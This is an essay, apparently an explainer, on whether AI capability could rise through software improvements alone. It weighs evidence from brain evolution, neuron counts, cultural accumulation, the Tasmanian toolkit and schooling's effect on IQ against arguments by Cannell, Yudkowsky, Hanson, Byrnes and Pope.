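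Counts of cortical neurons raise a harder problem for the scale view. *The uniqueness of the human brain* (2024) reviews three studies in which the number varied by 100% or more between people, in one case from 7.2 to 14.4 billion. Gorillas and orangutans have about 8 billion, so if these figures are right, some people have no more cortical neurons than a gorilla. Measurement error may explain part of the range, but if neuron numbers determined most of intelligence, the effects of such large differences should be obvious in everyday life.

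Wiring also seems to matter. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* (2011) describes a brain-scanning study in which people with more direct connections between brain areas had higher IQs. In a study of 29 people, those with the fastest communication across the brain had the best working memory.

### What changed in the genes

Genes provide another way to check whether evolution changed more than the brain's size. Some human-specific changes clearly add neurons. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* (2021) attributes the human brain's size mainly to growth that continues at the fast foetal rate into early infancy. Altered activity in a few regulatory genes was enough to produce this simple change. Experiments on organoids, small pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells, suggest a related mechanism. According to *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of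 the Brain*, one stage in the division of the cells that give rise to neurons lasts 17.5 hours in humans and 12.8 in chimpanzees. This fits the idea that more of these cells build up in humans before they start turning into neurons.

The gene ARHGAP11B, which apes lack, belongs in the same group. When researchers add it to mouse embryos, the cells that produce cortical neurons multiply and the cortex can start to fold. *The case for DUF1220 domain dosage as a primary contributor* (2014) hypothesizes that extra copies of a short DNA sequence had a similar effect throughout the evolution of monkeys, apes and humans.

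Other genes affect how neurons connect or signal. Humans have extra copies of the gene SRGAP2, and one of them makes connections between neurons mature more slowly and become denser. NOVA1 controls how neurons edit the genetic messages they use to make proteins. Nearly everyone alive has a version with one small change that Neanderthals didn't have, and mice with the human version make different calls. Neanderthal brains were as large as ours, so this change can't help explain brain size.

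Evolution changed both the brain's size and its wiring, but nobody knows how much the genes for each contributed to intelligence. A gene that multiplies cells in a dish is also much easier to notice than one that makes an animal learn slightly better, so genes for size may be overrepresented among those known.

### Large brains and clever small ones

An obvious objection to the scale view is that many animals with large brains aren't especially clever. Scientific American notes that a cow's brain is over 100 times larger than a mouse's, but the cow is no smarter. And a honeybee, whose brain weighs about a milligram, can find its way through mazes and landscapes about as well as a mammal.

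Neuron counts resolve part of this objection. The capybara, a giant rodent, has a 75-gram brain with 1.6 billion neurons. The capuchin monkey is far more inventive and has a smaller brain, at 52 grams, but Herculano-Houzel reports that it contains 3.7 billion neurons. Neuron counts also track intelligence better than the older measure, brain size relative to body size. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* (2022) points out that capuchins have larger brains for their bodies than gorillas do, but gorillas have greater cognitive ability.

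Whales are a more serious test. Earlier researchers estimated from small tissue samples that a minke whale has about 13 billion cortical neurons and a pilot whale more than 37 billion. If the second figure were right, a pilot whale would have more than twice as many cortical neurons as a person, and neuron count could hardly explain human intelligence. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, used Herculano-Houzel's method and found only 3.2 billion neurons in the minke's cortex, a fifth of the human number. They examined half of one animal's brain and doubled the result, so the work needs repeating, but the gap is much too large to come from a difference between the two halves.

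The same study found that the minke's whole brain has 57 billion neurons, twice the estimate for a chimpanzee, because its cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement, contains 54 billion. This is a problem for Herculano-Houzel's 2013 chapter, which suggested that our abilities might come simply from the total number of neurons in the brain. By that measure, a minke whale should be cleverer than a chimpanzee. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues avoid this conclusion by counting only the cortex. There are good reasons to focus on the cortex, but doing so also shrinks the human advantage. We have only about twice as many cortical neurons as a gorilla or an orangutan, and that twofold difference then has to explain the gap in ability between us and them.

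AI Impacts' *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* observes that birds are the only animals with a different kind of brain from primates that have reached similar neuron counts. The minke whale study finds that macaws, macaques and baboons have about the same number of cortical neurons, and describes all of them as highly capable. This supports Cannell's claim that quite different designs can work about equally well with similar numbers of neurons.

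The evidence from other animals best fits a mixed account. Having more neurons in the right part of the brain seems to help a great deal, but how densely they are packed, how fast they communicate and what they connect to also matter.

### When brains grew

If bigger brains came before new abilities, that would support the hardware view. Herculano-Houzel and Kaas estimated the neuron numbers below from the volume of fossil skulls (*In the Light of Evolution*). All dates are approximate.

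| Hominids | Lived from | Estimated neurons | Tools and fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Australopithecus* and *Paranthropus* | 4 million years ago | 27–35 billion | Oldest known stone tools, 3.3 million years ago |
| *Homo erectus* | 1.9 million years ago | 62 billion | Hand axes, 1.8 million years ago; possible use of fire, 1.5 million years ago |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* and Neanderthals | 700,000 years ago | 76–90 billion | Regular use of fire, 400,000 years ago |
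| *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 years ago | 86 billion on average | Farming, 12,000 years ago; writing, 5,000 years ago |

The earliest stone tools come from a time when hominids had about as many neurons as living apes. Some archaeologists question the date of those tools, but tools from at least 2.6 million years ago are widely accepted, and these are also older than *Homo erectus*. So toolmaking began before most of the brain's growth, and may have helped cause that growth by making meat and marrow easier to get.

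The date of cooking is more controversial. *Econeurobiology and brain development in children* (2024) says that *Homo erectus* began using fire about 1.5 million years ago. But burnt remains that old are rare, and it is hard to tell whether a campfire or a natural fire left them. Clear signs that people used fire regularly are about a million years younger. If cooking began that late, it can't explain how *Homo erectus* reached 62 billion neurons. The chapter suggests that cooking allowed neuron numbers to nearly double between *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens*, but an increase from 62 to 86 billion is only about 39%.

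The origin of language is hard to date because speech leaves no fossils. Estimates range from about 100,000 years ago to well over a million, so we can't tell whether language appeared because brains had reached a certain size or whether brains grew because people were already talking. Cannell's account requires the first explanation to be at least roughly true.

Human brains reached their present size hundreds of thousands of years before farming or writing, so the enormous increase since then in what people can do didn't come from more neurons.

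### What a bigger brain is worth in software

The evidence so far suggests that better hardware accounts for a large share of evolution's gains in intelligence, though probably not nearly all of them. Even if it accounted for all of them, an AI confined to software might still make large gains, because the hardware grew by only a small multiple. Evolution needed a physically larger brain to do more computation, but an AI can get some of the same benefit by using less computation for each piece of work.

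Suppose a developer wants a model that needs four times as much computing power to train and run as its current one, but can't buy more chips. A human brain is also roughly four times the size of a chimpanzee's. If better software makes training and running models four times as efficient, the developer can use its existing chips. Chan and colleagues estimate that training efficiency has been doubling about every 4.5 months. At that rate, a fourfold gain, or two doublings, would take about nine months, and Cannell's tenfold increase, or 3.3 doublings, would take about 15 months.

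The answer depends heavily on the rate of progress. The table includes the 4-fold and 20-fold yearly gains that Ho and colleagues got from different families of models, and the slower rate that Hernandez and Brown found for image recognition in the 2010s.

| Efficiency gain per year | Time to gain 4 times | Time to gain 10 times |
|---|---|---|
| 20 times | 6 months | 9 months |
| 6.3 times (doubling every 4.5 months) | 9 months | 15 months |
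| 4 times | 12 months | 20 months |
| 1.7 times (doubling every 16 months) | 32 months | 53 months |

Even the slowest of these takes a few years, compared with the millions that evolution took. So the fact that human brains are three or four times bigger than those of apes doesn't by itself show that software can't take an AI far.

However, the sums are about training efficiency. Running the larger model on the same chips also requires a fourfold improvement in inference efficiency, which may not come at the same speed. Memory may be a tighter limit than calculation. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), Cannell's follow-up essay, estimates that a brain can store about 10 terabytes, a hundred times as much as a high-end chip of the time. Such a chip could also do about a thousand calculations in the time it took to fetch one number from memory. A technique that saves calculations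 doesn't help much if the chip spends most of its time waiting for data. Software also might not keep improving at these rates if the supply of chips stopped growing.

Four or ten times the effective compute would give an AI a much smaller gain than the one from ape to human. In the formula that Ho and colleagues fitted to language models, ten times the training compute adds 0.168 × ln(10), or about 0.39 units of capability, which is less than the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Developers have increased effective compute tenfold many times, and most of those increases brought useful improvements that were much smaller than the difference between a chimpanzee and a person.

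One possible explanation is that brains benefit more from extra scale than today's AI models do. Herculano-Houzel suggests that because neurons work in combination, ability might rise exponentially with their number, or jump when the number passes a threshold. Another explanation, which Yudkowsky believes, is that evolution also found better algorithms. Cannell attributes most of what followed to language, which he calls a one-time transition. On his account, the extra neurons mattered so much because they took our ancestors across a threshold that language models have already passed.

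The comparison also leaves out how differently brains and AI models use their computation. Cannell estimates that a person thinks at about 10 tokens a second, or around 10 billion tokens over 30 years. GPT-3 trained on about 50 times as many tokens and GPT-4 on perhaps 1,000 times as many, but both networks were much smaller than a brain. A developer can use a similar amount of computation to train a huge network on one lifetime of experience or to train a network a hundred times smaller for far longer. Cannell thinks the smaller network knows more than any one person but is worse at solving unfamiliar problems. If he is right, the brain learns more from each piece of experience than today's models do, which suggests that AI software could still improve.

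### Cannell's doubts about better software

Cannell also doubts that software could make up for fixed hardware because he thinks there isn't much left to find. Over hundreds of millions of years, evolution repeatedly produced similar brain circuits. Neuroscientist Gerhard Roth told Scientific American that honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals all have the same basic arrangement of circuits for tasks such as vision and navigation. AI researchers then settled on neural networks too. Cannell thinks this makes it unlikely that anyone will suddenly find a method thousands of times better. He compares AI to video games, where programmers took only a few years to get nearly all the performance they could from each new machine, and no programmer could get a modern game engine to run on a 1970s Atari console.

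Convergence is weaker evidence than it looks, because all these animals build their brains from living cells and evolution can only modify what is already there. In the same Scientific American article, another biologist compares this to building a battleship out of modified aeroplane parts. Similar circuits in bees and crows may therefore be the best that neurons can easily do rather than the best way to learn, and an AI program doesn't have to be something that could grow from an embryo.

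Cannell also discusses *sudden* gains, within days or weeks, and his argument is much better on that point. An AI that redesigns its learning algorithm has to train a new model before it benefits. He assumes that each step up in ability takes about ten times as much training as the last. On fixed chips, if one step took a week, the next would take ten weeks and the one after that nearly two years, unless better software reduced the training needed. At the current rate, software takes 15 months to offset a tenfold increase in training. The AI could keep improving for years, but it couldn't advance several steps in a week unless it made discoveries much faster.

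If efficiency rose steadily, by sixfold a year, for the three years after Cannell wrote, it rose more than 200-fold in total. That suggests the field had not nearly run out of better methods in 2023, although developers were also adding chips throughout. One reader who replied to Cannell's follow-up essay guessed that software alone would provide a gain of 10 to 1,000 times before hardware became the obstacle. Even the low end of that range would match the tenfold increase that Cannell credits with producing human intelligence.

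Hardware must set some limit. Tomasik gives the example of AIXI-tl, an AI design that is optimal in theory but would need an astronomical amount of computation. He also quotes Robin Hanson, who worked in AI for nine years and never saw an architecture make a huge difference compared with other reasonable ones. Hanson's experience was from long before the switch to the Transformer, which did make a huge difference.

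### Engineers instead of evolution

Yudkowsky and Cannell both use evolution as a guide to what an AI could do. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, argues that evolution is a poor guide to how people will build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is AI that can learn and reason about almost anything a person can.

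Byrnes rejects an analogy in which people will write a simple search program that finds an intelligent program, as evolution found the human brain. The search will do the real design work, so the people who write it won't understand how the resulting program learns. That program will be able to think and learn without further help from the search, just as people can think and learn without further evolution. He expects some of this to happen, but not all of it together.

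He prefers to compare the human genome to the code that engineers write for training an AI. Learning during a person's life corresponds to training, and an adult's way of thinking to the trained model. No part of AI training corresponds to evolution in this comparison, because engineers write the code, whereas evolution produced the genome.

Part of Byrnes's argument is historical. The Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds, but they developed their aircraft by studying how flight works, building things and testing them, rather than by breeding thousands of machines and keeping those that flew best. Byrnes says that people likewise invented every well-known learning algorithm up to 2021, and that automated searches only adjusted a few settings.

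Byrnes also argues more generally that automated search works best for programs that run quickly and are too complicated for a person to write, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. A computer can test that program thousands of times a second, and no one could write down every way a truck might look. Learning algorithms are less suited to automated search, because one test can take weeks on a supercomputer and the principles behind them are simple enough for people to understand. He expects a learning algorithm found by blind search to run many orders of magnitude less efficiently than one that engineers designed, because nobody would understand it well enough to speed it up.

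The difference between evolution and engineering helps the case for software-only improvement. Evolution may have enlarged the primate brain because a few mutations could easily do it, even if a better learning algorithm would have achieved more. An AI that writes its successor's code is doing an engineer's work, and an engineer can make changes that no series of small, useful mutations would reach.

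But Byrnes's argument is about who does the designing, not how much better the design could get. He also accepts that a good learning algorithm may achieve little if the network is too small. His main example of what a simple, human-designed algorithm can do is GPT-3, and much of GPT-3's ability came from its scale.

He adds that a learning algorithm needs something worth learning. Early humans had little reason to share ideas if nobody was listening, or to listen if nobody was sharing. AI developers don't have this problem, because they can train their models on what people have already written down.

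## The view that intelligence is mostly learned from others and accumulates slowly

People who lived 50,000 years ago had brains much like ours, but they had no farms, writing or machines. In *Consciousness Explained*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that our ancestors' brains had grown to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's before language, cooking or farming appeared. Tomasik, following Dennett, concludes that the great rise in human powers came mainly from culture. Culture is learned software, but it improves by slow trial and error, much as genes do. A randomly chosen person cut off from society probably couldn't work out general relativity in a lifetime, and Tomasik expects that a single AI of human ability couldn't either.

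Dennett's order of events is well established for farming but not for language or cooking, which are much harder to date. The argument is therefore strong for the last 12,000 years and much weaker for the step from ape to human.

### Where the intelligence is

J. Storrs Hall, an AI researcher, takes the idea further in the Foresight Institute's *The Software of Civilization*. He thinks our minds are more the cultural software running on our brains than the brains themselves. In his view, almost everything a person knows comes from other people, and most of it would run just as well on someone else's brain.

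François Chollet, who created the AI programming library Keras, used a similar idea to argue against runaway AI progress in *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). He thinks human intelligence lies largely outside the brain, in books, tools, science and institutions. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have spoken a language of fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. Chollet adds that the achievements of today's most gifted people exceed those of others by far less than their test scores might suggest. He concludes that our surroundings limit us more than our brains do, so a better brain wouldn't change much. He also argues that civilisation already improves itself, at a roughly steady pace.

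Yudkowsky answered Chollet point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He argued that the cleverest people have nearly the same brains as everyone else, so their careers are weak evidence about what a mind 100 times larger or a million times faster could do. Relying on that evidence would be like concluding that no human could build a rocket because the cleverest chimpanzee never did. This is a good reply to the point about gifted people, but it leaves open how much of a new mind's advantage would depend on knowledge it had to gather first.

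In *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), Robin Hanson predicts that superintelligent machines will owe their abilities mainly to a vast stock of knowledge and to computing power, and only slightly to better architecture. Research on innovation finds that most of its value comes from many small improvements, and Hanson expects the same of intelligence because it covers so many tasks. He attributes human success to culture, which brings only small benefits until a species can pass on enough of it. In his account, humans crossed that threshold because language made copying more precise, while free hands and wide travels gave them more use for what they learned. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he thinks several modest changes to the brain were enough to make this possible.

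Hanson was sympathetic to Cyc, Douglas Lenat's project to give a computer common sense by entering facts by hand. Yudkowsky thought it unpromising. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later attempt to score the two men's predictions, lists this dispute among the easy ones to judge. Yudkowsky was right, because language models learned far more from text than Cyc did from hand-entered facts. They needed the Transformer architecture, so architecture mattered more than Hanson expected. But they would have had little to learn without an enormous amount of human writing, which supports Hanson's point about the importance of content.

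### How knowledge builds up

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich assembled much of the scientific case for this view in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). Its central idea is cumulative culture, in which each generation adds to what it inherits until people have skills that no individual could have invented. One of Henrich's examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people ate nardoo, a fern containing an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and knew how to prepare it safely. The explorers also ground and cooked nardoo but apparently missed the important steps, and they wasted away despite eating plenty of it.

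The method worked even if nobody knew why, and an intelligent stranger had no obvious way to deduce it. This is the best reason to think that an AI couldn't work out what a culture knows by reasoning alone. However, a modern chemist with a laboratory could find the enzyme quickly. Knowledge that took generations to discover by trial and error may take far fewer trials once people have a good theory, so knowledge doesn't have to accumulate as slowly as it did in past cultures.

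Henrich thinks that genes and culture evolved together, and that natural selection made people good at learning from one another. Psychologist Cecilia Heyes gives culture a larger role in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018). She argues that people learn even the mental tools they use for learning from others, such as imitation, language and working out what someone else is thinking. She compares these tools to reading, which is too recent for genes to have shaped but becomes fast and automatic with practice. She thinks genes supply a starter kit that includes a more sociable temperament, a tendency to attend to faces and voices, and stronger general-purpose learning and self-control.

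Imitation is the best test of Heyes's theory, because many psychologists believed newborn babies could copy facial expressions. In 2016, Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues tested 106 babies repeatedly during their first nine weeks and found no good evidence that they could copy expressions. Language is harder for her to explain. Children learn it very reliably, and Noam Chomsky and many other linguists think this is because much of the machinery is innate.

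If Heyes is right, people have improved how they learn, as well as what they know, without changing their genes. That gives some reason to think an AI could improve how it learns by changing only its software. But people developed these ways of learning over many generations, so her theory gives no reason to expect such improvements to come quickly.

### Apes and small children

If people differ from apes mainly in their ability to learn from others, small children should outperform apes at social tasks before they do so at anything else. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call et al., 2007) tested this prediction on 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children had been talking for about a year but were still years away from school.

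The children and apes all took the same 16 tests, which lasted three to five hours in total. Ten were about the physical world, such as following a hidden reward as its container moved, choosing the larger of two amounts, or reaching something with a stick. The other six were social. In one, the experimenter showed how to solve a problem that was simple but not obvious, then let the child or ape try. Others tested whether they could follow a person's gaze or tell what someone was trying and failing to do.

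| Share of correct answers | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tests, average** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Cause and effect | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **Social tests, average** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding what others see and intend | 65% | 40% | 36% |

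The children and chimpanzees tied on average on the physical tests, even though a child of that age already has a brain more than twice the size of a chimpanzee's. Chimpanzees were much better at using the stick (74% against 23%), but the children were better at three other tests of cause and effect. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the special human ability might therefore be understanding hidden causes of every kind, including other people's thoughts.

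The children's large lead over the chimpanzees on the social tasks depends heavily on the demonstrations. That part of the battery had only three trials but counts for a third of the social average. Without it, the lead falls from 38 percentage points to about 20.

Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, object that this experiment and others like it compared children raised in families with apes raised in institutions. The children had spent their lives among people who point at things and show them how things work. The groups also differed in age (the apes were 3 to 21) and in how the researchers recruited and tested them. Leavens and his co-authors cite an earlier experiment in which two apes raised in human surroundings did about as well as children at using a pointing gesture to find hidden objects. *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars* (2026)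 describes a similar double standard in field research, where scientists take human culture for granted but demand proof of it in apes.

These criticisms weaken the claim that evolution gave people special social skills more than they weaken the broader cultural view. If apes do better after a human upbringing, that is more evidence that upbringing matters.

Other results cast doubt on the physical scores. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the tests to 18 macaques and baboons, which did about as well as apes despite having much smaller brains. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for birds. The tests may be too easy or too coarse to detect large differences in intelligence. If so, a bigger brain could still bring a general advantage even though children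 and chimpanzees tied.

Culture may also have changed brains. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) found that zoo orangutans from the Sumatran species, which is more sociable in the wild, solved problems better than those from the more solitary Bornean species. This fits the theory that animals with more chances to learn from one another also evolve to learn better on their own. If so, some of the benefits of culture are in the genes, and an account that explains intelligence only by brain size and learned knowledge would miss them.

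### Did Tasmania lose technology because it had too few people?

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia around 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, its few thousand inhabitants had one of the simplest toolkits anthropologists have recorded. Earlier Tasmanians had made bone tools and eaten fish, but bone tools and fish remains had largely disappeared from archaeological sites by about 3,500 years ago.

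Henrich proposed an explanation in 2004, in a paper called *Demography and Cultural Evolution*. In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most people end up less skilled than that person, but a few do better by luck or insight. The average skill in a population of N learners changes by this amount each generation:

change in skill = −α + β × (0.577 + ln N)

Here α measures how much skill a typical learner loses in copying, and β measures how much learners vary. A bigger population is more likely to include someone who improves on the original. Keeping the skill from declining takes about 600 people if α is seven times β, and about 4,600 if it is nine times β. A small, isolated population would therefore lose its hardest skills first, however intelligent its members were.

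Anthropologist Dwight Read replied in 2006 that the Tasmanians' tools may have suited the way they lived. People don't need fishing equipment if other food provides more for the same effort. Krist Vaesen and colleagues reviewed the wider evidence in 2016 and concluded that population size doesn't explain past changes in cultural complexity. Henrich and other researchers answered that the theory concerns how many people share ideas, which can be very different from how many live in a place.

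Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd found in 2010 that Pacific island societies with larger populations had more kinds of fishing tools, and more complicated ones, but they compared only ten societies. Among hunter-gatherers, the risk of food shortages often predicts how complex tools are better than population size does. Maxime Derex and colleagues tested the mechanism directly in 2013, with a computer game in which groups of 2 to 16 players learned to make arrowheads and fishing nets. Larger groups were better at preserving and improving the skills. So group size can matter, but evidence from one island can't settle whether it mattered more there than changes in climate and diet.

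In this model, α is zero for an AI's stored knowledge because computers copy files exactly, so a single AI can keep everything it has stored. But the benefit of more learners grows only with the logarithm of their number, so going from a thousand learners to a million roughly doubles it. Copies of one AI also tend to make the same mistakes, which would keep β small unless the developer deliberately made the copies different.

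### What an isolated mind could add

On the cultural view, most of the growth in human ability since the Stone Age needed no extra neurons, which is encouraging for software-only improvement. But no single mind produced that growth, which is discouraging. Hall infers that the first AI able to think like a person will add one more researcher's effort to the field, and that progress will speed up significantly only when there are as many such machines as human AI researchers.

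Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, gives a fuller argument about whether any system can keep learning without limit. Every learner needs some bias, a tendency to favour certain explanations over others, to learn quickly from limited evidence. But a bias that helps a learner with one problem hinders it on another. An individual can therefore get stuck, while a scientific community contains people with many different biases, and eventually someone's bias suits the problem. Hall concludes that open-ended self-improvement would need a community of AIs at the level of research scientists, so it would take off more slowly than many people imagine.

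This condition looks much easier to meet now than in 2007, when Hall thought that only the world's ten or so most powerful supercomputers could run even one human-level AI. The chips that train a leading model can later run many copies of it, so the first AI capable of expert research could belong to a large community from the start. The community would lack the variety that Hall's argument relies on, though giving the copies different instructions and training could supply some.

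Chollet cites feral children as evidence that an isolated mind can do little, since children who grow up without human company never fully acquire language. This evidence is poor because most of the cases are badly documented and the children lacked care as well as culture. Yudkowsky adds that children have always grown up around other people, so there was no selection for brains that could develop without them. An engineer could design a mind without this weakness.

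Yudkowsky's best example of a machine that learned without human culture is AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that plays the board game Go. Human players had built up their knowledge of the game over many centuries. AlphaGo Zero started with no human games, played against itself for three days and became far better than any person. Yudkowsky sees no reason why a more general AI couldn't do the same for reasoning or science. He points out that humans also built up their knowledge without another civilisation to learn from.

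Tomasik thinks this result depends on the simplicity of Go. The rules are exact, the whole board is visible, and each turn offers a limited set of moves. Most real problems have none of these features. A computer can also determine at once who has won. An AI can practise mathematics and programming in a similar way, because it can check a proof or run a program. It can't learn medicine this way without a simulation of the human body accurate enough to show which treatments work.

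### A bottleneck that AI doesn't share

In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Quintin Pope uses the same history to argue against a sudden leap in AI. Some people expect such a leap because human abilities rose very quickly by evolutionary standards. Pope attributes that rise to how unusually wasteful evolution is. Nearly everything an animal learns in its life is lost when it dies, and only its genes, which change very slowly, pass to the next generation.

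Pope estimates that a brain updating itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Even if culture preserved only one part in 10,000 of what people learn, it would gather information around 100,000 times faster than evolution. Once people could teach their children, learning that had previously been lost began to accumulate, and this didn't require the human brain to become much better at learning.

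These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody knows how an update in a brain compares with a generation of natural selection. But Pope's explanation doesn't depend on the exact figures, and it shows why AI developers can't expect the same leap. They already use most of their computation to train large models, and they keep the results, so there is no billionfold waste for an AI to remove.

One reader of the essay replied that Pope explains only the first leap in human abilities, and that a second followed once enough modern people had come together. This objection is fair, and suggests that connecting many AIs could itself bring gains. Pope accepts that AI could advance quickly by contributing to AI research or by seeking out useful new training data, but expects both to be less abrupt than the arrival of human culture.

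A smaller version of the bottleneck remains. A model's weights usually stay the same after training, so when one copy works out how to solve a difficult problem, the lesson is lost unless someone saves it in notes or uses it in later training. If software could pick out the useful lessons from the copies' daily work and teach them to every copy, AI would get some of the benefit that people got from culture, without any new chips. Nobody knows how large the gain would be, because much of that work is routine and developers already train on some of it.

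### Starting with the library

An AI doesn't have to repeat the 12,000 years since farming began, because a language model learns during training from a large share of what people have written. Tomasik doubts that this would make it superintelligent. He argues that humanity collectively wrote the internet and has already read most of it, so it may hold few surprises. But no person has read more than a tiny part of it. A model trained on the literature of many fields can match a method from one field to a problem it solves in another, a connection people miss when they never read each other's work. This advantage comes from software, though a model can use it up.

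The written record also leaves things out. Burke and Wills saw the Yandruwandha's food but didn't learn how to make it safe. Surgeons, cooks and laboratory technicians know things they have never put into words. An AI without a body can learn these skills only from recordings, or from people who try to describe what they do.

AI differs from people most in how it can share new knowledge, because a developer can copy a trained model instead of teaching each new one from the beginning. So if human culture accumulated knowledge slowly mainly because teaching is slow, AI culture could accumulate it very quickly.

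### Discoveries that have to wait for the world

Human culture also accumulated slowly because people had to wait to see the results of what they tried. A farmer who tries a new way of planting has to wait for the harvest, and copying files faster does not shorten that wait. Pope expects an AI to have trouble extending its skills to a new field without data from that field, just as scientific theories can make only limited progress without experiments.

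Suppose a medical discovery takes ten years, four for thinking and planning and six for observing patients. An AI that did all the thinking instantly would still need six years, so the work would go only about 1.7 times as fast. It could speed up the work further by choosing more informative experiments, running several at once, or finding a quicker measurement that predicts the result. Yudkowsky is right that needing *some* experience of the world doesn't mean needing a great deal. How much an AI needs will vary by question.

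Mathematics and much of computer science need almost no contact with the outside world. Chemistry and molecular biology need laboratories, but good simulations can reduce the number of experiments. Questions about ageing, ecosystems or the effects of a new law take the longest to answer, because the processes under study take years.

AI research is closer to mathematics than to medicine in this respect, since its experiments run on the same chips as the AI. Yudkowsky guesses that if AI researchers' brains ran 1,000 times faster while their computers stayed the same, progress might speed up only 50-fold. Even this speedup, heavily reduced by waiting for the computers, would be far greater than any in the history of human culture.

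## How far schooling, literacy and number words change human thinking

Schooling is the closest human example of improving software while the hardware stays fixed. A year in a classroom gives a child new knowledge and methods without adding neurons. If schooling makes people much better at thinking in general, an AI that can change only its software might also improve generally. If schooling mainly teaches separate skills, the AI may have to improve one skill at a time.

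### What a year of school adds

Comparing people who left school early with people who stayed reveals little about whether schooling raises intelligence, because children who do well on intelligence tests tend to stay longer. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people, all from studies that dealt with this problem in one of three ways. Some studies compared adults who had similar scores as children but then got different amounts of education. Others used changes in the law that kept pupils at school longer. The rest used the birthday cut-off for starting school, which can place children born a few weeks apart in different school years.

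| What researchers compared | People | Average age at the final test | Gain per extra year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults with similar childhood scores | 51,645 | 63 | 1.2 IQ points |
| People before and after a change in the law | 456,963 | 48 | 2.1 IQ points |
| Children on either side of a birthday cut-off | 107,204 | 10 | 5.2 IQ points |

The average IQ is 100, and about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115, so even two points a year is a useful gain.

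The best-known change in the law was in Norway, which raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972. Districts made the change at different times, so researchers could compare men of the same age with different amounts of schooling. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* (2015) describes the timing as essentially random and reports that each extra year of school added about 3.7 points to men's scores at age 19.

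The birthday figure of 5.2 points is probably higher than the lasting gain. The children took the tests while still at school, and many of the tests covered school subjects. The gain was 6.2 points on tests of school subjects and 3.8 on the others. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no study of this type that followed the children into adulthood.

The figure of 1.2 points per year of education comes mostly from older people, and the effect shrinks with age, from 2.2 points at 18 to 0.5 at 83. The 1.2-point figure may also be too high. A childhood test measures ability imperfectly, so two children with the same score can differ in ability, and the more able one is more likely to go to university and to score well later. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* (2024) makes this criticism of research on higher education and asks whether an extra year at university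 raises intelligence at all.

The changes in the law provide the best evidence, and they show no sign that the gain fades with age. Their main limitation is that they affected only pupils who would otherwise have left early. If two points a year were typical, ten years of school would add 20 points, enough to move an average scorer above about nine in ten people. But nobody has properly tested whether the gains add up in this way, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob expect later years to add less than earlier ones.

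The pandemic made it possible to test whether disrupted schooling lowers intelligence scores. *Students' intelligence test results after six and sixteen months of irregular schooling* found that German pupils scored lower in 2020 than pupils of the same age had in 2002 and 2012. After another disrupted year, they had improved by about the normal amount but hadn't caught up. Other things could have changed since 2012, so school closures may explain only part of the gap.

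### Better thinking or better test-taking

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists use the term general ability, or *g*, for whatever the tests have in common. Schooling could raise *g*, or it could teach skills that help with only some tests.

*Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* tested whether education is linked to general ability (*g*) or to specific skills, using data on 1,091 Scots who took an intelligence test at 11 and a range of tests at about 70. The best-fitting model linked education directly to particular tests rather than to *g*. The sample is one group from one country, and the design relies on an imperfect childhood score. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob left the question open because most of the studies they combined didn't measure *g*.

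An article on the economics site Econlib (2013) says that practising for an IQ test raises scores without making people more intelligent, and suggests that education may be a weaker form of the same practice. It quotes the psychologist Steven Ceci, who observed that schools teach the answers to many of the questions on popular IQ tests.

If that were the whole explanation, gains should be largest on tests of vocabulary and general knowledge. In the studies of changes in the law, an extra year of school added 2.3 points on tests of reasoning, memory and speed, but only 1.0 on tests of knowledge. The difference could easily be chance, but it doesn't fit the sceptical account. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* (2020) suggests that lessons might help with unfamiliar problems because knowledge can supply better strategies, and because school may demand more reasoning and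 memory than a job or unemployment would.

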